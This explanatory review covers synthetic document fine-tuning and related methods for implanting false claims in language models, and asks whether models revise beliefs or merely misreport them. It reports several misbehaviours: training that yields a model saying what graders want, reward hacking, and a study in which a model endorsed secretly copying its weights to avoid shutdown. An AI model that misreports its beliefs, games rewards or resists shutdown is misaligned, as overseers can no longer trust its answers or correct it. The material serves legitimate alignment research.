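# Context-bound and partial belief revision in fine-tuned language models

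## Fine-tuning on a false claim, and two readings of the result

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, in a stage called pretraining. With each passage, the training procedure slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. In the process, the weights come to store a good deal of information about the world. For example, a model pretrained on thousands of recipes will complete "preheat the oven to" with a sensible temperature. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant or to teach it a specialist subject.

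Fine-tuning can also teach a model something false. Suppose a model gives 350°F as the temperature for baking a cake, which is the usual advice. Researchers fine-tune it on texts that give 450°F, and it then answers 450°F. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, ran this experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, among others. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, repeated it on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model whose weights Meta has published. Both papers' cake claims also include other bad advice, such as using frozen butter and, in the later paper, a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract, but the temperature is enough to follow the argument. Here 450°F is the *implanted claim*, the one the researchers want the model to hold, and 350°F is the *original claim*, the one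 it held before.

The new answer leaves a question open. Does the model now hold that cakes bake at 450°F, or does it only say so?

### Two readings and what they predict

On the first reading, *belief revision*, the implanted claim has replaced the original one wherever the matter comes up. On the second, *misreporting*, the model asserts 450°F but still relies on 350°F in its other reasoning and its actions. A cook who learned the wrong temperature from a misprinted cookbook is an example of the first, because he has a false belief about cakes. Misreporting is more like a waiter who praises the fish because the owner told him to but eats the chicken himself, since he has no false belief about the fish.

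A direct question cannot distinguish the two readings, because both predict the same reply. The evidence has to come from situations in which the temperature matters but nobody asks for it. Slocum and colleagues give the model practical jobs, such as writing code for a smart oven or making a web page with a sample recipe. They also ask about consequences of the claim without mentioning it, such as which heat-related safety rules a commercial bakery kitchen needs. Finally, they ask for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations that chain together several guessed quantities. For example, a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

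| Test | Belief revision predicts | Misreporting predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question: how hot should the oven be for a cake? | 450°F | 450°F |
| Related inference: what does a bakery spend on oven upkeep? | A figure that assumes ovens running at 450°F | A figure that assumes ovens running at 350°F |
| Action: program the cake setting of a smart oven | The code sets 450°F | The code sets 350°F |

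A claim can have implications well beyond what it states. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a post on the same training method, gives the example of a model trained on the claim that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025. If the model has revised its beliefs, it should also think astronomy textbooks are more likely to need updating in 2026.

The predictions in the right-hand column are less certain than they look, since they depend on how far the pretence extends. A model that misreports might well put 450°F in a web page recipe for the same reason that it gives 450°F in conversation, since people will read both. The oven code is a better test, because the number controls an oven's temperature. A maintenance budget is better still in principle, as the temperature may affect the estimate without appearing on the page, but then nobody can see which temperature the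 model used. Slocum and colleagues have a second language model judge whether each answer fits the implanted or the original claim. They instruct it to mark an estimate as ambiguous when neither set of baking practices shows up in it, and they leave ambiguous answers out of the score. The judge therefore has the least evidence in the settings where a model has the least reason to keep up a pretence.

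Arguing with the model helps show whether it believes the claim or is only pretending to, but the evidence is limited, because a sincere believer can be persuaded by a good argument and a committed liar can refuse to concede.

### Why it matters which reading is right

The difference becomes serious when the people who train a model are wrong. Developers commonly train chat models by having people or other models rate their answers, then making highly rated answers more likely. If the graders sincerely believe that cakes bake at 450°F, they will give a low rating to 350°F, and the model will shift towards answering 450°F. It may do so because it has come to share the graders' belief, or because it has learned to tell them what they already think. The rating depends only on the answer, so it does not favour either process.

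If belief revision is the right reading, the graders have produced a mistaken model. It will ruin cakes and get bakery budgets wrong, but the error is visible because its statements match its behavior. Anyone who notices the error can correct it much as they would correct a textbook.

If the misreporting reading is right, fine-tuning has produced a dishonest model. The model may still bake cakes correctly, but training has rewarded it for giving an answer that the rest of its reasoning contradicts. Nothing in that habit is specific to baking, so it could carry over to any question on which the model can guess what the grader wants to hear. Experiments would have to test whether it does. If so, the model's answers would be a better guide to what graders want than to the subject or to what the model will do next. For anyone who hopes to supervise AI systems by asking them questions, a dishonest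 model is a worse outcome than a mistaken one, even though the mistaken model makes more baking errors.

The cake experiments do not reproduce this situation exactly, because their models learn from documents that take the false claim for granted and no grader scores their answers. Slocum and colleagues came a little closer when they trained on invented conversations in which an assistant recommends 450°F. This worked as well as documents when the model learned to predict both sides of the conversation, but less well when it learned to predict only the assistant's replies, as is standard. This is still training by imitation rather than reward, so conclusions about graders rest partly on analogy.

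Researchers also have reasons to implant false claims, and how fully the model must believe them depends on the purpose. Wang and colleagues taught a model wrong instructions for making the poison ricin, so that a user who got past its safeguards would get useless instructions. If the model were only misreporting, a cleverer user could still extract the correct ones. Another idea is to give a possibly hostile model false information about the security of the laboratory that runs it. Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't require full belief, because it is enough to make the model less sure of its situation.

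### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

These experiments use *synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF), which further trains a model on many machine-written documents that treat the implanted claim as true. The documents imitate the kind of text used in pretraining. The two research groups follow nearly the same steps.

1. **Universe context.** The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It supplies background, supporting reasons and consequences. From this description they draw a list of key facts.
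2. **Document types.** For each key fact a language model lists kinds of document that might mention it, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
3. **Document ideas.** The model expands each type into specific plans. For the cake claim, one might be a handout on oven settings for apprentice bakers.
4. **Full documents.** The model writes out the plans, usually several documents for each. In the experiments of Slocum and colleagues a document runs to about 500 tokens, the word-sized pieces in which a model handles text.
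5. **Revision.** The model criticizes and rewrites each document, removing unfilled placeholders and any passage that contradicts the universe context, such as a stray mention of 350°F.
6. **Training.** The researchers fine-tune the target model on about 40,000 of these documents. Slocum and colleagues mix in another 40,000 pages of ordinary web text. The training task is the one used in pretraining, predicting the next token, with no questions and no marks.

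The universe context answers questions that a false claim alone leaves open and that a model could answer in many ways. Slocum and colleagues illustrate this with another of their claims, that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The claim alone doesn't establish whether the length of the year changes or something keeps it the same. Similarly, a baker would ask why a cake baked at 450°F does not burn on the outside. In one of their invented conversations, the assistant explains that the high heat produces a perfect dark crust and a quick, even rise.

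The revision step strengthens the effect, but less than Wang and colleagues originally reported. In June 2025 they corrected their initial finding of a large benefit, because a bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts. Revision had been repairing damage caused by the bug. Slocum and colleagues also found that one round of revision helps and a second adds nothing.

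The documents apparently need to agree with each other and state the claim plainly, while looking authentic matters much less. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the invented experts in the documents with well-known real ones, or removed the credentials altogether, the results hardly changed. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model rated the documents on most topics as highly artificial, but training on them still worked. The training usually begins to work between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Generating the full 40,000 cost about $80 per claim with the model Slocum and colleagues mostly used, which a student project could afford.

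The variety of the documents had a different effect, which bears directly on the two readings. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many distinct prompts had produced them, from a single prompt that yielded only paraphrases of the universe context up to a very diverse set. This made little difference on direct questions but a large difference on tests of indirect reasoning and practical use. A model can thus learn to give the implanted answer from text with little variety without learning to do much else with it, and direct questions alone would not have revealed this.

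Models trained on the synthetic documents alone tend to bring up the subject of the implanted claim in unrelated conversations. To reduce this, Slocum and colleagues mix the documents with web text and put a short fixed tag at the start of each document. The model is not trained to predict the tag itself, but it learns to produce such text after the tag and volunteers it less often elsewhere. The researchers have thus deliberately made the model's behavior slightly context-dependent. This mainly affects how often the model mentions the claim, and they report that it leaves the depth of the implanted belief largely unchanged.

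Fine-tuning on documents can be compared with two other methods, prompting and direct editing. Prompting puts the false claim in the instructions that precede a conversation and leaves the weights unchanged, so its effect disappears when those instructions are removed. Direct editing changes the weights without training on documents. A method such as AlphaEdit looks for a layer that stores a fact and computes a small change there, linking the subject (the right oven temperature for a cake) to a new object (450°F).

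### What "belief" means in these experiments

Wang and colleagues define belief in a fact loosely, as "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts". They add that it remains uncertain whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense, but the experiments do not depend on the answer. A *context* here is the setting of a test: the task, the format, the role the model plays, and whether anyone asks it to scrutinize the claim.

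Slocum and colleagues measure what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They test whether the model uses the claim in related tasks and reasoning, whether it stands by the claim when challenged and after longer thought, and whether it represents the claim internally the way it represents true statements. For the third test they mainly use *truth probes*, simple classifiers that learn to separate true from false statements by the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a text. The behavioural part of belief depth can be called *uptake*, the extent to which a fine-tuned model answers, reasons and acts as if the implanted claim were true.

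The two definitions differ over a model that only pretends to believe a claim but does so perfectly. If a model treated 450°F as correct in every context anyone could devise, it would believe the claim by the standard of Wang and colleagues. That position is defensible, since an undetectable pretence makes no practical difference. But Slocum and colleagues note that training might get a model to act as if a statement were true without really believing it, and they look inside the model partly for that reason. They also warn that a model may represent an implanted claim differently from ordinary truths for reasons unrelated to disbelief, so the internal evidence does not automatically outweigh the behaviour.

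Neither definition specifies how wide a "wide range" of contexts must be, or what to conclude when a model's answers differ between contexts. This matters because most of the results are averages, which can hide very different outcomes. A model that gives the implanted answer 60% of the time might be inconsistent on every question, or it might consistently answer 450°F in a kitchen context and 350°F in an exam.

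Real results often fit neither belief revision nor misreporting cleanly. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on the false law of gravity. The model then used that law to solve a physics problem, but it picked out the true law when shown descriptions of both and asked which was right. A model that had revised its belief should have failed the second test, and one that was merely misreporting should not have used the false law in its working. Such mixed results are a reason to consider a third category, compartmentalized belief.

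## Where a trained claim is used and where it is not

A model can use a false law of gravity to solve a physics problem, then reject that law when it has to choose between two descriptions. Such a model needs a separate score for each setting because one overall score would not show the difference.

### A score for each context

Let b(p, c) be the share of a model's answers that follow an implanted claim p when researchers ask it a batch of questions in context c. If the cake model sets 450°F in 18 of 20 oven programs, b is 0.9 for that claim in that context. The model's *profile* for the claim is the set of these values, one per context. Uptake is *context-bound* when the values differ between contexts and the differences recur with new questions of the same kinds.

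An average score over contexts doesn't show where a model uses a trained claim. A model that scores 1.0 in a kitchen setting and 0.2 in an exam has the same average as one that scores 0.6 in both, but only the first model's use of the claim is context-bound.

The differences have to be repeatable because results from small batches of questions vary by chance. With 40 questions per context and b near 0.5, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or about 0.08, and for the difference between two contexts it is about 0.11. A gap of 0.2 could therefore be noise, but a gap of 0.6 almost certainly isn't.

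The model also needs a profile from before fine-tuning, because b can be high for reasons unrelated to the training. Slocum and colleagues implanted some claims about surprising real events that were too recent for the model's pretraining data, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. The implanted version often said that the event never happened, and the original model already tended to favor that version.

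Some differences between contexts are also irrelevant to uptake. A model that has come to believe the 450°F claim has no reason to change its advice on bicycle repair, so its ordinary bicycle advice isn't evidence of a gap in uptake. And if it reads a reliable cookbook and switches to 350°F, it may have responded to evidence. Contexts are informative when the two claims lead to different answers and the model has received no new information about ovens.

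### Three ways to implant the same 24 claims

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane. Another was that Kansas voters approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution, when in fact they rejected it. A third was that the Berlin Wall was a fabrication of Western intelligence.

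The researchers implanted each claim by prompting, AlphaEdit and SDF. For prompting, another language model wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), each as convincing as possible, and they kept the most effective. For AlphaEdit, they broke the universe context into single-sentence facts and rewrote each as a link between a subject and an object.

They then tested whether the model used the claim where it was relevant, through practical tasks, questions about causal implications and Fermi estimates. One claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices matching Fibonacci ratios, an effect supposedly discovered in 2018 by a fictional Dr. Elena Marconi. The practical task for this claim was to repair a failing trading algorithm. The SDF model built the theory into its code and cited Marconi. The AlphaEdit model designed a trading alert system that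 used Fibonacci price levels, as many real traders do, but left out the theory. When asked whether a finance degree should require more psychology and neuroscience, the SDF and prompted models said yes and gave the implanted research as a reason. The AlphaEdit model set out the case for each side and suggested a compromise.

Prompting and SDF both produced high uptake on these tests across the 24 claims, though the least plausible claims were the main exception. AlphaEdit mostly failed. The SDF result is more notable than the prompting result because the practical tasks look nothing like the training documents.

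The Fermi estimates should be read with some caution, because a model can use the implanted claim in its stated reasoning without much effect on its estimate. One question was about the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programs that combine behavioral psychology with quantitative finance. The prompted model's answer gave the implanted theory as a reason for the field's growth and estimated about $23 million. The AlphaEdit model's answer never mentioned the theory and estimated $23.4 million. These are single answers, so the figures themselves mean little.

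AlphaEdit failed because a story like the Kansas vote is hard to reduce to links between short phrases. The model cannot connect a short sentence, such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%", to the other sentences about Kansas. When a sentence is long, the method picks up the surrounding words along with the subject and alters the wrong association. Generating many more rewrites of each sentence did not consistently improve the results.

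### What happens when the model has to scrutinize the claim

Prompting and SDF have different effects when someone challenges the claim. Slocum and colleagues first asked open questions about the subject, without pressuring the model, and then changed the context around the questions in three ways.

- **Warning.** A system prompt tells the model "You were just finetuned on something false" and instructs it to answer from common sense and first principles.
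- **Critique.** The model sees a text that follows the implanted claim. The prompt attributes the text to a different model with some false beliefs and asks what is false in it. The model then answers the original question again.
- **Debate.** A second language model argues against the claim over four turns, pointing out contradictions.

| Context | Prompting | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
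| Practical tasks | High for most claims | Low | High for most claims |
| Causal implications and Fermi estimates | High | Low | High |
| Warning | Falls sharply | Low | Falls slightly |
| Critique | Falls sharply | Low | Holds except for the least plausible claims |
| Debate | Model often gives up the claim | Low | Holds for most claims |

The two models differed on the Kansas claim. Under the warning, the prompted model answered that voters had defeated the amendment, while the SDF model still answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%. In the critique, the prompted model marked the result as false and gave the real one, 59% of voters against. The SDF model's critique contained a muddled objection about whether courts were still blocking a six-week abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

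The prompted model's results are context-bound, and misreporting explains them well. The model treats the prompted claim as true because its instructions tell it to, and returns to the original one when told to say what it really thinks. Prompting does as well as SDF on practical tasks and indirect reasoning, so those tests alone cannot show that a model has revised its belief. Tests involving scrutiny are needed to distinguish the two methods.

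The debate is probably the weakest of these, because holding out against bad arguments isn't much evidence of conviction. In the printed Kansas debate, the opponent mostly objected that a 52–48 victory was too narrow to change the law at once. This is a poor argument, since a narrow majority can still pass an amendment, and the SDF model answered it with details about rural turnout from its universe context. In a separate test, the SDF models kept the claim even when the researchers pointed out outside facts that contradicted it. They often replied that the matter required a "nuanced understanding", which avoids the contradiction.

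Slocum and colleagues trained models on English documents only, then asked the open questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The models followed the implanted claims as often as they did in English. This shows that SDF ties the claim to the subject and not just to English phrases. It doesn't show that the model believes the claim, because the prompted models followed their claims in the other languages equally well. Adding up to ten unrelated, provocative clauses to a question didn't make the SDF models follow the claims less often either. That counts against the idea that fine-tuning merely trains a model to repeat a claim when it sees the right keyword.

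### The gravity case

The claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law gives the clearest split within a single model. Under Newton's law, the force between two masses is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between their centers and G is a constant. The implanted version replaces r² with r³. If a spacecraft doubles its distance from the center of the Earth, the pull on it falls to a quarter under the real law and to an eighth under the implanted one.

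Slocum and colleagues report that their SDF model used the inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but correctly identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. They describe the case in one short paragraph, and the appendix transcripts they point to are about the Kansas vote instead of gravity. The case would be weak evidence on its own, but Wang and colleagues found nearly the same split in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a different developer's model, so the pattern seems repeatable in the sense that the definition requires.

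As with Haiku, belief revision cannot explain why the model calls the law false. Misreporting is harder to rule out from the physics problems, since a model that was only pretending would also use the implanted law in its visible calculations. But Slocum and colleagues also found that beliefs about the law of gravity affected the models' estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The two are indirectly connected, because under an inverse-cube force a planet nudged off a circular orbit spirals inward or outward instead of settling into a slightly different orbit. A model that was only pretending would have little reason to change those estimates.

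The model thus seems able to use the false law for calculation and inference, but it also retains the information needed to reject it. Which of the two it uses depends on the task.

### Mentioning a claim and holding it

A low score in some context may only mean that the subject didn't come up. A model can also score high because it keeps raising the subject, even if it isn't committed to the claim.

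SDF can make a model bring up the subject of a trained claim where it is irrelevant. Slocum and colleagues implanted the false claim that an advisory committee to the US drug regulator unanimously endorsed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. After SDF with no precautions, a model might mention Relyvrio when asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy, or work the drug's trial results into advice on writing a novel. Slocum and colleagues counted any reference to the drug or the committee vote as a mention, whether it followed the implanted claim or the true one, so a high mention rate is not evidence that the model adopted the implanted claim.

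Mention and uptake can be separated, but not perfectly. The remedy described earlier, web text plus a fixed tag before each document, lowered the rate of these mentions almost to the original model's level and left uptake largely intact. Without the web text, mentions rose again. Training the model to predict the tag as well reduced uptake, especially on causal implications. Some other remedies also reduced uptake. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also reports that measures against this kind of bias affect how far a model's answers follow the false claim.

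In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues told SDF models that they had recently been fine-tuned on false information and asked them to identify it. Models trained without the precautions sometimes named the subject of the implanted claim, but they did so about as often when told that the information was true. They named the subject because heavy training had made it prominent, which is easy to mistake for recognizing that the claim was false. Asking a model for any "surprising" beliefs also tended to bring out the claim, probably because the synthetic documents use words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do.

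Answers that mention neither claim also affect the scores, because the tests treat them differently. For open questions, the judging model excludes unclear answers. For causal implications, it is instructed to generally count an answer that never mentions the false claim as following the true one. Suppose that four of ten answers use 450°F, one uses 350°F and five mention no temperature. If the judge excludes those five, b is 4/5, or 0.8. If it counts them for the original claim, b is 4/10, or 0.4. The model's behavior is the same in both cases, so part of any gap between these two tests may come from the scoring.

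A model can also act on a claim without presenting it as its own belief. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned one model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of different false claims, each document preceded by its own claim in a tagged part of the prompt. They wanted the model to believe any new claim placed in the tag. They counted an answer as a success only if it acted on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time, rising to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The original model scored low both because it refused to use some claims and because it almost always cited the prompt when it did use one.

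How often the new model cited the prompt depended on the task. On causal implications and Fermi estimates, for claims about matters before the model's knowledge cutoff, its citation rate was close to that of models each trained with SDF on only the claim in question. On practical tasks, it cited the prompt far more often than they did. Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to discourage these citations. The citations became rarer, but the researchers warn that the training makes the measure harder to trust, because a model can learn to stop naming its source without changing how it regards the claim.

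### Documents that change opinions but not actions

The practical tasks in Slocum and colleagues' study depend directly on the implanted claim. For example, an oven program needs a temperature. Models seem to use the claim less when it is less closely connected to the task.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a study presented at ICML 2026, compares two kinds of training. For one, the researchers fine-tuned models on multi-turn conversations expressing liberal or conservative views, then tested them on direct political questions, broader questions about worldview, and a practical task that measures gender bias. The models' ideology shifted less as the questions moved further from the training topics, but the training still influenced behavior on the practical task. For the other, they used SDF with documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis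 (diagnosing conditions that would never have caused harm). This changed the models' sentiment on directly related questions but not on loosely related ones, and it didn't change their behavior on practical tasks.

The study concludes that training on stated preferences carries over to actions more readily than training on facts. Its abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The study's two parts also differ in several ways, including the subject matter, the format of the training text, and whether the text expresses values or describes facts.

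The difference between facts and values seems a more likely cause than format alone, since Slocum and colleagues could implant their claims about as well with conversations as with documents, provided the model learned to predict both sides. A person can learn that conditions on factory farms are terrible and still give a friend a good recipe for roast chicken. The fact changes what the person does only if they also have a view about how to act on it, and the SDF documents may not have supplied one. If so, unchanged behavior on the practical tasks is weak evidence that the model failed to accept the facts. The cake claim doesn't require an additional view of this kind, because anyone who accepts 450°F and wants a good cake will set the oven to that temperature.

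Other work supports both sides of the contrast. Conversational training on a narrow subject can evidently shift a model's views well beyond that subject. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on left- or right-leaning questions and answers about economics, and the model's views shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste.

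*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a failed attempt to use document training against the side effects of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this sometimes begin to misbehave in unrelated ways. The researchers tried to prevent the spread by first teaching Llama 3.3 70B, through SDF, that reward hacking is compatible with good behavior because it helps developers find flaws. They used about 56,000 documents containing some 200 million tokens, roughly ten times as much synthetic text as Slocum and colleagues used for a single claim, but the training didn't protect the model. Because the claim is partly a judgment about what is acceptable, the failure can't be explained only by the model having learned facts without a value to act on.

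*Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* used SDF to teach a model that by 2027 some advanced language models count as moral persons. The model scored highly on measures of belief depth. In a scenario about the welfare of AI models, it argued with the person testing it, declared itself a moral person and endorsed secretly copying its weights to avoid shutdown. In scenarios that involved moral conflicts between humans and AIs but raised the subject less directly, it mostly behaved like the original model. The moral status of AIs plainly bears on such conflicts, so irrelevance is unlikely to explain the difference. This looks like context-bound uptake, in which the claim affects the model's behavior mainly when the scenario is about that claim. However, the post also found that prompting alone was effective, so the model may have been partly playing the role that the welfare scenario suggested.

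An implanted claim may also spread unevenly in the model's internal states. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used truth probes and found that in a smaller model, the change spread to related beliefs but also altered unrelated ones. In a larger model, unrelated beliefs stayed the same, but the change didn't always spread to related ones.

### Could the questions explain the differences?

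A simpler explanation for the uneven use of an implanted claim is that the model holds each claim with a single strength and some tests are harder than others. If s is the strength of the claim and d(c) is the difficulty of context c, the model follows the claim when s is greater than d(c). A weakly held claim would then pass the easy tests and fail the hard ones, even if the model did not keep separate beliefs for different contexts.

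Slocum and colleagues used the same questions and scoring system for the open, warning, critique and debate tests, so the difficulty of the questions cannot explain the contrast between open questions and critique. The tests differ in the material around the question, and in the critique test the model answers the original question a second time. The practical tasks, causal questions and Fermi estimates use different questions, so differences between those scores are much harder to interpret.

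The single-strength account also makes a testable prediction: the order of difficulty of the contexts should be the same however the model acquired the claim. Prompted models pass the tests of indirect reasoning but fail under the warning, so the warning is the harder test. Models trained only on paraphrases of the universe context do well on direct questions but poorly on indirect reasoning, so they should also do poorly under the warning. If they did well under it, no single ordering of the tests would fit both kinds of model, and the account would be wrong.

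Cueing is a more serious worry. The critique prompt states that the text comes from a model with false beliefs, so a cooperative model will pick out something to label false. In a text about inverse-cube gravity, the law is the obvious candidate. Some of the practical tasks contain cues that favour the implanted claim. The trading task's description includes the remark that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain price levels, which is close to stating the claim. Slocum and colleagues partly allow for this by telling the judge to ignore anything the model could have inferred from the task. The SDF model's reference to Marconi still counts under this rule, because it could not have been inferred from the task.

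The cue alone cannot explain the critique results, because the same prompt had very different effects on different claims. The Kansas model received it and still failed to identify the false result. Prominence alone cannot explain them either. If the model simply picked out whatever the training had made most prominent, it should have rejected plausible claims as readily as implausible ones, and it didn't. At most, the cue gives the model a chance to use contrary information that it still has.

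The wording of the prompt still matters. Slocum and colleagues asked a model to critique a text, which the prompt attributed either to the model itself or to another model. In some cases the model was moderately better at finding the falsehood when the text was attributed to another model. The content was the same under both prompts, so its difficulty does not explain the difference.

Adding a system prompt that asserted the implanted claim slightly increased SDF models' uptake of some claims but significantly reduced uptake of the least plausible ones. Perhaps a model evaluates an outlandish claim when the prompt states it openly, but uses the claim without evaluating it when solving a physics problem. This would fit the gravity case, though nobody has tested it directly.

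Strong cues can also sway a model that has had no false training. Slocum and colleagues tested models in a setting with a web search tool. When the search returned a detailed account of the true facts, the SDF models' uptake of the false claims dropped substantially. When it returned a detailed account of the false claims, the original model largely accepted them, despite its correct prior knowledge. The two effects were about the same size for most types of claim. An SDF model giving up its claim after a web search is therefore not evidence that the implanted claim is especially weak, since search results can override ordinary knowledge too.

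*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that how much a belief varies with context probably depends more on its content than on how the model acquired it. If so, researchers should compare how an implanted claim and a genuine one on a similar subject vary with context. For gravity, they could give the original model a text stating the inverse-square law, tell it that the text contains false beliefs, and count how often it rejects the law. If it often did, the critique result would show more about the model's willingness to agree with the prompt than about inverse-cube gravity.

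## Why implausible claims take hold less firmly

The claims that a fine-tuned model gives up under critique are mostly the ones that were least plausible to it before training. In Wang and colleagues' first experiments, SDF implanted all but the most implausible claims. Slocum and colleagues planned for this effect of plausibility by sorting their 24 claims into four classes.

### Uptake in the four classes

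| Class | What the model has to override | Example of an implanted claim |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Nothing, because the pretraining data end before the event | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025 |
| Before the cutoff | Reports of a recent event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the breakaway LIV Golf league in 2022 |
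| Subtle | Technical knowledge that exposes the claim on closer inspection | Roman concrete heals its own cracks by absorbing methane |
| Egregious | Basic scientific or historical knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

After SDF, uptake is mostly high for the first three classes in this table, both when the model uses the claims and when it is challenged on them. It drops for the egregious claims, such as those about the law of gravity.

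Longer reasoning seems to weaken implanted beliefs less than critique does. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims, two of them egregious, in Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. They told it to think critically and used four methods to make it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None consistently lowered the model's belief in the claims. On the cake claim, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. However, the result is averaged over all six claims, so it could hide a modest drop in belief in the two egregious ones.

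Slocum and colleagues defined the classes using rules of thumb that roughly track how hard a claim is to implant, so it isn't very surprising that the class they expected to be hardest was the hardest. Besides the original model's lean towards the false versions, the after-cutoff class has the problem that its scores cover only the answers the models gave. The original model declined to answer about half of the open questions because the event lay beyond its knowledge, while the fine-tuned model declined about a fifth.

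A claim about events after a model's training cutoff can still be implausible. Sutradhar and Roger sorted about 10,000 invented claims into the same four classes. One of their after-cutoff claims is that in March 2026 the physics laboratory CERN announced a "chrono force", which acts only on particles moving faster than nine-tenths of the speed of light. No pretraining document contradicts the announcement, but such a force fits poorly with much of physics. Most egregious claims were hard to implant with their method, which puts the claim in the prompt, and after-cutoff claims also scored poorly. Sutradhar and Roger explain the after-cutoff result by how models attribute the claim. A model that knows nothing about an event tends to cite the prompt as its source, which their scoring counts as a failure, so the result has little to do with plausibility.

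Egregious claims are harder to implant even without fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues filled the prompt with example exchanges, some of which assumed the false claim was true, and this fell short of SDF most clearly on the egregious claims. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reports that less plausible claims are also harder to spread among interacting AI agents. If the same pattern appears in prompting and conversation, a quirk of fine-tuning can't fully explain it.

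### Predicting uptake from a claim's prior plausibility

A better test needs a measure of plausibility from before the training. Slocum and colleagues tried two. One was the original model's rating of each of the 24 claims from 1 (impossible) to 10 (true), with 5 for a claim that is false but conceivable. These ratings predicted uptake only weakly. The other used multiple-choice questions in which one option matched the false implanted claim and another matched the original claim. They recorded the probability the original model gave to each, and the average log-probability of the false option predicted uptake much better. An S-shaped curve fitted to these values gave an r² near 0.6 on most measures of uptake, so it accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims.

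One possible reason the model's probabilities do better than its stated opinion is that a ten-point scale barely distinguishes between very unlikely claims. A claim with a probability of one in a hundred and a claim with a probability of one in a million might both get a rating of 1, but their base-10 logarithms are −2 and −6.

The 0.6 figure is imprecise because it is based on 24 claims. If it were the square of an ordinary correlation, its 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.8. The figure may also overstate how much plausibility helps the training. A claim that the model already favored would score fairly well afterwards even if the training did nothing, and the after-cutoff claims start with high scores. Repeating the regression without those claims, or on the gain in uptake instead of its final level, would show how much of the fit comes from those claims.

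The link between prior probability and success was known before SDF. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, inserted single-sentence facts in GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, small models that are now mainly of historical interest. They used two kinds of fine-tuning and two direct editing methods. They defined the *perplexingness* of a new fact as

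−log P(o\* | s, r),

where P is the original model's probability for the new object o\* ("plant") after the subject s and relation r ("a cat is a kind of"). They measured the failure of an edit by the same quantity after the edit. On 2,000 facts from a standard collection, perplexingness and failure were positively correlated for all twelve combinations of model and method, but the correlations ranged from 0.64 down to a negligible 0.06. On the researchers' own set of 198 facts about categories, the correlation reached 0.89 for fine-tuning GPT-2 Large and disappeared for the direct editing methods on GPT-J.

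They also found no significant relationship between the probability of the original fact and success. If this holds for SDF too, whether a claim takes hold depends more on how implausible it is to the model than on how confident the model was in the original fact.

### More documents and more varied ones

More training text can still increase uptake of egregious claims. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 documents were enough to produce high uptake on open questions for subtle and before-cutoff claims, but uptake of egregious claims kept rising as the number increased to 40,000.

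The documents also have to differ from each other. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues fixed the amount of training and reduced the number of distinct documents, so the model saw each one more often. This did little to reduce uptake of the more plausible claims. But for one egregious claim, labeled "ignore comment", uptake on open questions fell from 80% to 50% when the number of distinct documents was cut from 40,000 to 2,000 (about 20 passes over the smaller set). The size of this drop may not be typical, since it comes from a single claim, but the researchers report that uptake fell for egregious claims generally.

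### What Bayes' rule predicts

Bayes' rule states how much a rational agent should change its confidence in a claim when it sees new evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a set of documents has a likelihood ratio of 500.

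- **Prior of 0.3.** The prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 500 gives 214, which is a probability of about 0.995.
- **Prior of 0.001.** The prior odds are 0.001/0.999, or about 0.001. Multiplying by 500 gives 0.5, which is a probability of about 0.33.

The same evidence makes the more plausible claim nearly certain but leaves the less plausible one with a probability below one half. A second, independent set of equally strong documents would raise that probability to about 0.996.

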